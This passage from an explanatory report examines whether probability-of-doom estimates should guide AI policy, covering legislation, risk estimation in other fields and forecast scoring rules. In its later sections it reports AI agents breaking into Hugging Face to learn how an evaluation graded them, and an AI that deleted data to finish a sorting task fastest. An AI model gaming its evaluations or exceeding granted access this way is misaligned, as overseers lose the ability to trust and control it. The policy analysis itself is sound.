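Three years later, Hubinger's "more than 10%" was presented as a national emergency. The two figures could easily describe the same belief, but Khan was speaking to people who had heard AI researchers say 50%, while most of Hubinger's readers had never heard a figure. A 15% risk is reassuring compared with 50%, but appalling compared with the risk that people accept from aircraft or power stations. Someone who knew only that an official's p(doom) was 15% couldn't tell whether she wanted to calm people or alarm them, or which laws she would support.

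People use such a figure in three ways. One is to signal that informed people are worried. The exact value hardly matters here, and Cruz would presumably have been just as startled by 8% or 30%. People can also send that signal without a percentage. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote only that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", and reporters quoted him alongside Hubinger. But a senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring him "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

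Advocates also use a figure to get a particular measure adopted. Lieu treated the warning as further support for a bill he already had. A higher number normally serves this purpose better, but it doesn't help anyone choose between measures. In the same week, people used the same warnings to argue for a kill switch, a select committee, a special session and a ban on superintelligence, which differ enormously in cost and in whom they would affect.

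Finally, an official could use the figure to calculate whether the harm a policy would prevent outweighs its costs. If officials did this, changing the estimate from 10% to 1% would sometimes change their decision. None of the lawmakers quoted in the coverage reasoned this way in public. Menin came closest by asking for a number, but she didn't get one. Even with a straight answer, she wouldn't have known how much each of the bills before her would reduce the risk.

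The public record therefore contains plenty of signalling and advocacy based on these probabilities, but no calculations that use them. Officials might have done some in private, but there is no sign of them in the bills. The critics' worry about laws resting on p(doom) is therefore somewhat premature. The figures can still do harm, because a frightening number can push an issue to the top of the agenda without anyone having to show where it came from. Critics who want governments to justify their policies publicly can object to that as well.

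### What the laws measure instead

Existing laws on the most advanced AI models don't rely on a p(doom). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the kind of incident. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

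The law applies only to "foreseeable and material" risks. This wording takes likelihood into account but sets no percentage, so courts and regulators will have to interpret it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and an inspector can check both figures.

The harm threshold is also far below extinction, which would mean about 166 million times as many deaths as the 50 in California's definition. A legislator who is certain that AI will never wipe out humanity could still vote for this law, because a cyberattack that kills 51 people is bad enough to justify asking companies for a safety plan.

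New York's RAISE Act started from similar premises. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach more closely. Lieu's federal bill also avoids probabilities. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it.

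The European Union comes closest to building probability into the law. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. But whether a general-purpose model needs extra scrutiny depends on its capabilities and reach, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to qualify. Developers who sign a July 2025 code of practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of several dangers from their own models, including loss of control. They may give these estimates as figures, on a scale or in words. This task is much narrower than estimating p(doom), since a company has test results for its own model and can say what safeguards it has added.

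Governments have also passed up a chance to adopt an official estimate. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the backing of some 30 countries, gives no probability of extinction or loss of control. It describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. The Korea Times cites the report as evidence that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". The disagreement supports that claim, but it doesn't mean experts agree that a disaster is unlikely.

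### Rare disasters with official probabilities

In other fields, governments act on probabilities of rare disasters, sometimes using thresholds fixed in advance. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to devastate a city. When its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice, as its rules require. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% in February 2025, and within about a week further observations had reduced it to almost zero.

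Astronomers get such a figure by working out which orbits fit the telescope observations and what share of them end in a collision. Many orbits fit at first, and new observations rule some out. The probability rises while Earth stays within the shrinking region where the asteroid could pass, then usually drops sharply when Earth falls outside it. The collision would be a unique event, like human extinction, but the laws of motion are well tested and astronomers can collect more data that everyone accepts on each clear night.

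Nuclear regulators have no such laws for a whole power station, so they build the probability up from its parts. The US benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers list the chains of failures that could cause it, then combine measured failure rates for pumps, valves and backup generators. Carlsmith's arithmetic is similar, but he has no record comparable to the thousands of observed pump failures, because nobody has yet observed a power-seeking AI causing $1 trillion of damage.

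The nuclear estimates can also be compared with the accident record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, three of them at Fukushima, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is two and a half times the benchmark, although many of those years come from older reactors that weren't designed to meet it. Even with good data on components, the calculation can leave out events such as one tsunami disabling the backup generators of several reactors at once. Regulators still find the method useful because it shows which part of a plant to fix.

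For a single reactor, the benchmark for an accident that might kill nobody works out at about 0.1% over ten years. This is a hundredth of Hubinger's lower bound.

The UK's National Risk Register covers a much wider range of threats, so officials have to accept weaker evidence. They take a reasonable worst case for each threat and place it in one of five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. A severe pandemic falls in the 5–25% band. That is plausible, because the world has had five influenza or coronavirus pandemics since 1918, which implies about a 21% chance of at least one in any five years. Counting only the two worst, those of 1918 and 2020, gives about 9%. Two events are enough to choose a band this wide, though they provide little basis for a precise number.

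The British government uses some probabilities that nobody can derive from a long series of past cases. The register's likelihood for a particular kind of terrorist attack, for example, depends heavily on intelligence and expert judgement. The experts are judging a specified scenario over two years, though, and agencies are watching the people who might carry it out. In the 2023 edition, officials classed AI as a "chronic risk", along with long-running problems such as antimicrobial resistance, and gave it no likelihood score.

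## The argument that the estimates are too unreliable for policy

No law yet depends on a p(doom), but a government that paused AI development because of a 10% chance of extinction would be relying on one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such estimates to set policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would want to see the evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI.

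Their argument has five premises:

- A government that restricts people owes them an explanation, so if it acts on a probability it must be able to explain the probability.
- A forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar things have happened, by deriving the figure from a model they both trust, or by relying on judgement.
- No past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count.
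- Nobody has a tested model of how it would happen.
- Good judgement has to draw on past cases or a model, so it can't make up for the lack of both.

People who make this argument conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on the existing estimates. A reassuring estimate of 0.001% would need the same kind of support as one of 10%.

### Past frequency

Choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, but it is easier for some events than for others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it counts, which is tolerable for an insurer. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change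 of currency, all of which had happened before.

People have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by comparing it to the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps settle the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

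The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that although extinction by AI has no precedent, its parts do. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether it could surpass them at everything. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data because that was quickest, which is some evidence about whether AI will do what its makers intend. And since people came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson proposes that forecasters estimate a probability for each part and multiply them.

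These precedents are relevant, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they deny that such cases have any bearing on the central uncertainties. But we can't calculate a frequency from stories of AI systems misbehaving, because nobody collects the uneventful cases. For extinctions, the frequency depends on which species one counts. People have wiped out a tiny share of the world's insect species, while most of the large mammals of the Americas vanished within a few thousand years of people's arrival. A forecaster who compares humanity to those mammals will get a much higher estimate than one who compares it to insects.

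Optimists have the same difficulty, because the argument that most technologies turned out fine also depends on a choice of reference class. In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating AI catastrophe as just one distant possibility among many. Alexander reports that LessWrong users call the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis" and refuse to take part, because defending one base rate over another takes as much argument as tackling the question directly.

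### A trusted model

A good enough model can give a probability without any past cases. For example, a poker player who holds four hearts and swaps her fifth card knows that 9 of the 47 cards she hasn't seen are hearts. She can work out that her chance of completing the flush is 9/47, or about 19%, even if she has never played before.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a well-supported estimate of extinction risk is the one for asteroid impacts, which combines a model with past observations. The 3.1% chance of impact for asteroid 2024 YR4 was calculated from that asteroid's orbit, but estimating the chance that any asteroid causes a global catastrophe takes a different method. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend that relationship to impacts larger than anyone has seen. They use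 data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, that every tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer, and that a catastrophic impact has 100 million times as much energy. That is eight tenfold increases, so a catastrophic impact happens once every 8⁸ years, or about 17 million years. The chance of one in a given century is about 1 in 170,000.

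Even this estimate could be several times too high or too low. If impacts become seven times rarer at each step, the interval falls to 5.8 million years, and if they become nine times rarer, it rises to 43 million. But people who disagree about whether the factor is seven or eight can check which fits the same record of impacts better.

AI has no equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict how much computing power AGI will need. The forecasters assume that AGI must perform about as many computations as a human brain, then guess how many a brain performs. Both assumptions are much weaker than those about asteroids, and neither bears on whether people would lose control of AGI.

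Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI with Covid. Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospital admissions and the severity of cases into models that predicted deaths, then checked the predictions against actual deaths. AI researchers also have measurements, such as how often an AI system deceives its users in a laboratory test, but they have no model that turns those measurements into a chance of extinction. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise separates risk from uncertainty and sees limits in models that assume a catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail.

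### Judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think judgement always draws on past cases or on some model of how things work, even when the forecaster doesn't explain how. A doctor may suspect a rare disease before she can say why, but her suspicion is worth something because she has seen many patients. If there are no relevant cases and no good model, a forecaster has nothing to base a judgement on. She could instead point to her record of accurate predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

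Narayanan and Kapoor looked for the missing support for the estimates in the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Some participants imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined it accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or leaving people alone and going to space for resources. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't see why it should count for more when a forecaster does it.

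A forecaster who discounts her estimate for possible mistakes in her reasoning, as the forum writer with the 17.42% figure did, has to guess how large the discount should be, because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. For a poorly understood danger, this guess may affect the final figure more than all the earlier analysis.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI-risk podcast Doom Debates, accuses the critics of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in the notes to *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). On a Bayesian view, every probability, including the insurer's, is a degree of belief. Past accidents and physical models are evidence that shapes the belief, so an estimate based on judgement isn't an inferior kind of probability.

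Narayanan and Kapoor ask why one person's credence should decide what another person may do. They don't think p(doom) is meaningless, so Shapira's point, which would be a good one against someone who did, doesn't answer them. In the earlier Mars example, two people applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and ended at 43% and 6%. Bayes' rule doesn't give a minister who sees both figures a reason to prefer one of them.

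Calling the estimate a personal belief doesn't solve the reference class problem either. The Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, a person has to decide whether to treat it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or something without precedent, and each description suggests a different number.

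Tokson relies on judgement in a simpler way. He thinks policymakers should listen when most experts warn of catastrophe, and he wrote in 2024 that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. But the median answer to AI Impacts' best-known question in 2023 was 5%, so fewer than half gave 10% or more. At least half did so only in the following round. Tokson adds that regulators needn't wait until the dangers are "quantified to the last decimal place", but critics hadn't asked for that precision. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the estimates differ enormously.

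Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave the fullest defence of using such forecasts in policy. Like the rationalists, she prefers numbers to vague words, and she thinks numerical forecasts are useful even for events with no obvious precedent. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's forecasters put the probability at 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

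That is an impressive result, but the forecasters could watch Russian troops gather at the border, knew of many earlier invasions, and found out within three months whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by AI have much less to observe, far fewer precedents, and much less chance of soon learning whether they were right.

Hickman's other example is closer to what a government might need. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. An official with this information would know to watch for such an attack and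 that it would change mainly the sceptic's mind.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his stated estimate. This gives Hickman some support, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". But the sceptic could fix it by raising his estimate of extinction or lowering his estimate of the attack, and his estimate of extinction would still be far below 10%.

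Hickman herself writes that the details of the spread of p(doom) forecasts matter less to policymakers than identifying what would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which can be checked fairly soon. The two sides therefore agree about much of practical forecasting, and neither gives much weight to the p(doom) figure itself.

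### Reasons people could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not restrict people because of a disputed belief that those people could reasonably reject. Political philosophers call this kind of requirement public justification. Suppose a government stops companies from releasing their most powerful models for anyone to download, because such a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers and small businesses that use these models would lose access to them, and could fairly ask why. The requirement doesn't apply to someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby, since nobody has to act on those odds.

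A bare "10%" fails the requirement because it gives the businesses nothing to examine. Tokson objects that the principle would also invalidate a great deal of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification even though they could only estimate the risks and many reasonable people rejected the premises.

Tokson is right if the principle demands reasons that no reasonable person rejects, since hardly any contested law would meet that standard. A milder version would require the government to give its reasons in a form that those affected can examine and dispute. Most regulation meets this milder requirement. A patient may be unable to follow the statistics behind a drug ban, but a rival expert can obtain the trial data and point out the regulator's mistakes.

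The milder version doesn't automatically exclude a probability that comes with published reasoning. Carlsmith, for example, explains each step of his estimate. He gives a 40% chance that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a critic can dispute his reasons. But those reasons don't show why the figure should be 40% rather than 10%. Changing only that figure to 10% would reduce his total from 5% to about 1.25%.

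Carlsmith's reasoning could therefore justify a law that makes sense whether the risk is 1.25% or 5%, such as one that requires companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour. It couldn't justify a costly ban that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 3%, because the choice between the two estimates rests on a judgement that he can't convey to the people who would bear the cost. On this reading, requiring public justification rules out fewer policies than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it rules out the ones that depend most on the exact estimate.

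Their own advice is compatible with this. They want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough, and they praise the 2022 tournament for its openness. They want governments to ignore surveys that only report the average of researchers' numbers.

### Who has to prove what

Estimates could be too low as well as too high, but Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons to think they are too high. They defend this in a footnote, arguing that high estimates are being used to support laws that restrict freedom, so the people who want those laws must justify the estimates and answer doubts about them. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone argued for restrictions because the risk was low.

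This is a reasonable rule for a ban, but it has less force against measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for research into defences. Narayanan and Kapoor draw that distinction themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which restated their case in April 2025.

The rule also assumes that people are free to build AI and that regulation interferes with that freedom. Someone who thinks AI might kill her sees the company as the one interfering, because it is exposing her to a danger she never agreed to. In some industries, the law already places the burden of proof on the company. A drug company, for example, has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Whether AI companies should bear the same burden depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so deciding who has to prove what requires some view of the risk.

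Failing to prove that the risk is high doesn't show that it is low. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on the 2024 essay. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable, but pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also called restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. He asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He thought the argument that forecasts are unreliable supported neither restricting AI development nor leaving it unrestricted.

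Narayanan and Kapoor gave fuller reasons for their claim in 2025. They argued that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many users dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect all of them, and would keep most outside researchers from studying the models' safety. These mechanisms are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how often such effects occur or offer a tested model of them. By the standard of the 2024 essay, their reasons can support the claim that restrictions might backfire, but hardly the claim that they are likely to.

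Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Englander asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk turned out to be high. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents might do both, but other measures can't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging open models would spread the means of defence if AI is an ordinary technology but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. They recommend doing it anyway, cautiously, while preparing to change course. That choice is hard to defend without believing that the dangerous case is fairly unlikely.

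### Changes of position since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor still make the argument about probabilities but have softened some of the conclusions they drew from it. In their 2025 restatement, they repeat that estimates of AI risk lack "meaningful epistemic foundations", or good grounds for belief. They add that the effects of each policy are also uncertain, so much so that nobody can be sure whether some policies would help or harm. On public justification, though, they now ask governments to "attempt" to avoid restrictions that people could reasonably reject, which leaves room for exceptions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explained why they saw little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people.

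In May 2026 they replaced the simple rule with a scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but requires a stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They place a proposed voluntary scheme for companies to have their models evaluated before release fairly low on this scale, and they call export controls on chips a "modest" intervention. Licensing every powerful model would come much higher. This position is more workable than the one Tokson attacked, because it no longer treats every disputed restriction alike.

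Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered what they called a middle ground between the views of cybersecurity specialists and those of the AI safety community, which had largely treated such incidents as a failure to give AI the right goals. That month, *At a glance*, an index of their writing, still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational work.

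Other sceptics also took the incidents seriously without accepting the percentages. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, think software can do terrible damage without a will of its own, and they want governments to examine the particular ways it could. On the other side, neither Hickman nor Tokson appears to have published a change of mind.

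The incidents weaken one premise of the original argument. In 2024 most examples of AI escaping its makers' control were laboratory curiosities, but now there are real break-ins to investigate. Officials could start to count them by severity, as scientists count small asteroid impacts, and estimate how often a more damaging one should occur. They would have to be careful about extrapolating to much more severe incidents. Asteroids strike at much the same rate from century to century, but companies replace their models every few months and change their safeguards after each failure. A large asteroid also does its damage in much the same way as a small one, while an AI system that killed everyone would have to do many things that the agents at Hugging Face never attempted.

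## Whether skill at forecasting rare catastrophes can be checked

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good forecasting record can make up for having no past cases and no tested model. They argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting extinction, because extinction resembles nothing forecasters have practised on, very rare events barely affect a forecaster's score, and the answer comes too late. Their claim about scores is mathematical and depends heavily on the test's design.

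### Two ways to grade a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of an 80% chance of rain:

- It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. For the same forecast:

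- It rains: ln 0.8 = −0.22
- It stays dry: ln 0.2 = −1.61

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she thinks an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Her expected score worsens to 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100%.

The Brier and log scores differ most when something very unlikely happens. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Someone who called the event impossible gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity, from which her average can never recover. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for existential risks for this reason.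 Some researchers also want to punish underestimates more than overestimates, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this because they think forecasters should report honest numbers and let policymakers decide which mistake is worse.

### From elections to extinction

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say her record shouldn't change anyone's mind, and they're right. She built that record by weighing polls and past results and learning from her mistakes after each election, and she has no comparable evidence or feedback for predicting alien landings.

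Superforecasters are in a better position than she is, because they have done well on many subjects, not just one. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that their records come from questions with horizons of two years or less. Those questions were about things like bond yields and naval clashes, where forecasters could look up what had happened in similar cases. Their success shows that some people are better than others at finding and combining evidence, but we can learn much less from it about how they do when there is hardly any evidence to find.

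### The forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record couldn't show skill at forecasting extinction even if extinction did resemble the events in it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability in her set and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities in his set but never reports less than 1%, so he gives 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.2% or one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for her to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

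Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. The derivation has four steps:

- F and G behave differently only on events with a true probability below ε, which is one event in a hundred.
- On those events, F's expected advantage is tiny. It is roughly ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to roughly ε² and ε³, or 0.0001 and 0.000001.
- Luck makes individual scores vary a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average score is typically off by √(0.1/N).
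- F's advantage becomes visible only when this error is much smaller than the advantage. That requires N to be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, those are 100 million and 1 trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect from a forecaster's record that she systematically overestimates tail risks.

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the derivation leaves out constants. A fuller calculation, not theirs, under the same assumptions gives about two billion forecasts for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score. So the estimate is sound and, if anything, slightly generous to F.

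### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The huge numbers come from letting F and G judge different events. F might get events that are nearly coin flips, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while G gets near certainties. That luck takes an enormous number of forecasts to average out. But forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, which cancels most of it.

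The figures in the rest of the discussion of F and G were calculated for this report and don't come from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Suppose F and G both answer the same 100,000 questions. On about 99,000 of them the true probability is 1% or more, so F and G give identical answers and get identical scores. On the other 1,000 or so, the true probability averages 0.5%, so about five of the events happen. Under the log score, F gains about 5 points on G in total from the events that don't happen, because she gave them lower probabilities than he did. She loses about half a point on each of the five that do, or about 2.5 points in total. Her average lead is therefore about 2.5 points, give or take about 1.6, and she beats G about 93% of the time. Under the Brier score she beats him about 95% of the time.

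| Test | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included (own arithmetic) | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions (own arithmetic) | roughly 100,000 | roughly 100,000 |
| Same questions, true probability below 1% (own arithmetic) | roughly 1,000 | roughly 1,000 |

The last row follows because the other 99,000 questions contributed nothing. An organiser can pick out the useful thousand without knowing the true probabilities, since they are the ones on which F and G gave different answers. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, so their errors would raise the number, but not to a hundred million.

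G's mistake is also far milder than the one people worry about with AI, since he says 1% when the true probability averages 0.5%. A forecaster who says 1% for events that are really one in a million is 10,000 times too high, and her error is much easier to detect. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happens would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so her 1% is hard to defend after 300 such questions with no event.

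Underestimates take the same number of questions to expose. If someone says one in a million for events that really have a 1% chance, there is a 95% probability that at least one of 300 will happen and ruin his record. So 300 shared questions would be enough to expose either forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor call skill evaluation "extremely sensitive" to underestimates and insensitive to overestimates, which is true of the penalty for a single event under the log score.

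Testing whether a forecaster tends to overstate the probability of rare events would take roughly three questions divided by the stated probability. That is about 100 questions for the 3% that the median AI expert gave for extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, and about 800 for the median superforecaster's 0.38%. This wouldn't test the extinction forecasts themselves.

### What remains of the objection

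Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall score can hide exaggerated tail risks. In another of their examples, forecaster A puts extinction from AI at 1%, B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. That could be because A is more accurate about everyday events. Being five percentage points off on an ordinary question adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, where higher is worse. That is 25 times the 0.0001 added by saying 1% for a one-in-a-million event. Scoring the rare questions separately would fix this.

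Existing forecasting records aren't much use for checking skill at predicting rare catastrophes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that the platforms built by the company Cultivate Labs, including Good Judgment Open, accepted only whole-number percentages. F would have to enter her 0.2% there as 0% or 1%, and a forecaster who put the chance at one in a million would have the same two options.

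Organisers could fix that quite easily, and they could find plenty of rare events to ask about, such as whether each of a hundred countries will have a coup next month. A good record on such questions would show that a forecaster doesn't inflate small probabilities in general, but not that she understands how AI might escape human control. A specialist might judge coups badly and AI well.

For AI, the closest questions would be about unlikely disasters on a smaller scale, such as an AI system shutting down a national power grid within a year. There aren't 300 independent questions of this kind. At 30 new questions a year, organisers would need ten years, and by then the questions would have covered several generations of AI systems. The events would also share causes, since one badly behaved model could bring about a dozen of them in a week. Because 0.99³⁰⁰ assumes independent events, 300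 related questions would provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose simulated worlds as another source of practice. Forecasters would estimate probabilities below 1% and see how often the events happen, which could teach them what a 0.1% chance feels like. But they acknowledge that a century of research has found it hard to get training on one kind of problem to carry over to another.

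Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still holds in a different form. Exaggerated tail risks can in principle be detected with a practical number of questions, but there are too few questions that both resemble extinction by AI and will be answered in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability has an incentive to report the higher end of her range, because the log score penalizes underestimates so severely. A footnote to their essay correctly says that she should report the mean. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, a proper score rewards her for reporting 1%. That is close to the top of her range when one counts in powers of ten, but it isn't a distortion, because her own beliefs imply a 1% chance of the event.

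### Grading forecasters against each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method that the 2022 tournament used to reward forecasts on long-run questions. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer, so they can award the prizes within days.

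The idea is that forecasters can best predict what other careful forecasters will conclude by working out the answer carefully themselves. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, do a quick search and write 100 million, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The first two options stop working if everyone knows that Anna always does the modelling and expects that hard work will lead to the same number.

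To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided them into three groups of about 430. One group competed for prizes on the Brier score, another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its prizes drawn by lottery. The typical error was 0.53 standard deviations below the lottery group's mean for the group scored on actual outcomes, 0.52 below for the group scored against the panel, and 0.34 below for the lottery group. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which graded a range of estimates for each question, scoring on actual outcomes worked slightly better.

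This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try, but weaker evidence for the full method, because the participants weren't predicting each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such techniques, describes the set-up as closer to a proxy score, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers judged that the teams' recommendations held up in hindsight.

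Forecasters in both studies had plenty of data. When data is scarce, the method can reward forecasters for agreeing on a mistake. In the paper's mathematical model, each forecaster reports a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to report. The model assumes that everyone's information is scattered evenly around the truth, so her own estimate is also her best guess at theirs. But if she believes the risk of extinction is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about being right, she will report (1 × 10% + 9 × 1%)/10, or 1.9%.

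Karger and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They imagine a forecaster who has read an important article in a language her rivals don't know, and who would score best by ignoring it. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. But the two sides in the tournament knew each other's arguments about AI and still disagreed, so hard work did not bring their forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that reciprocal scoring can deal with long delays but can't supply a reference class or solve the problem of tail risks.

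The tournament also produced a result that seems to favour the sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues add in their 2025 paper on the tournament that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This might mean that better judges see less risk, but it might also be because most people assume that others think roughly as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate who made that assumption would have been right about the others, whether or not the estimate was any good.

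### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

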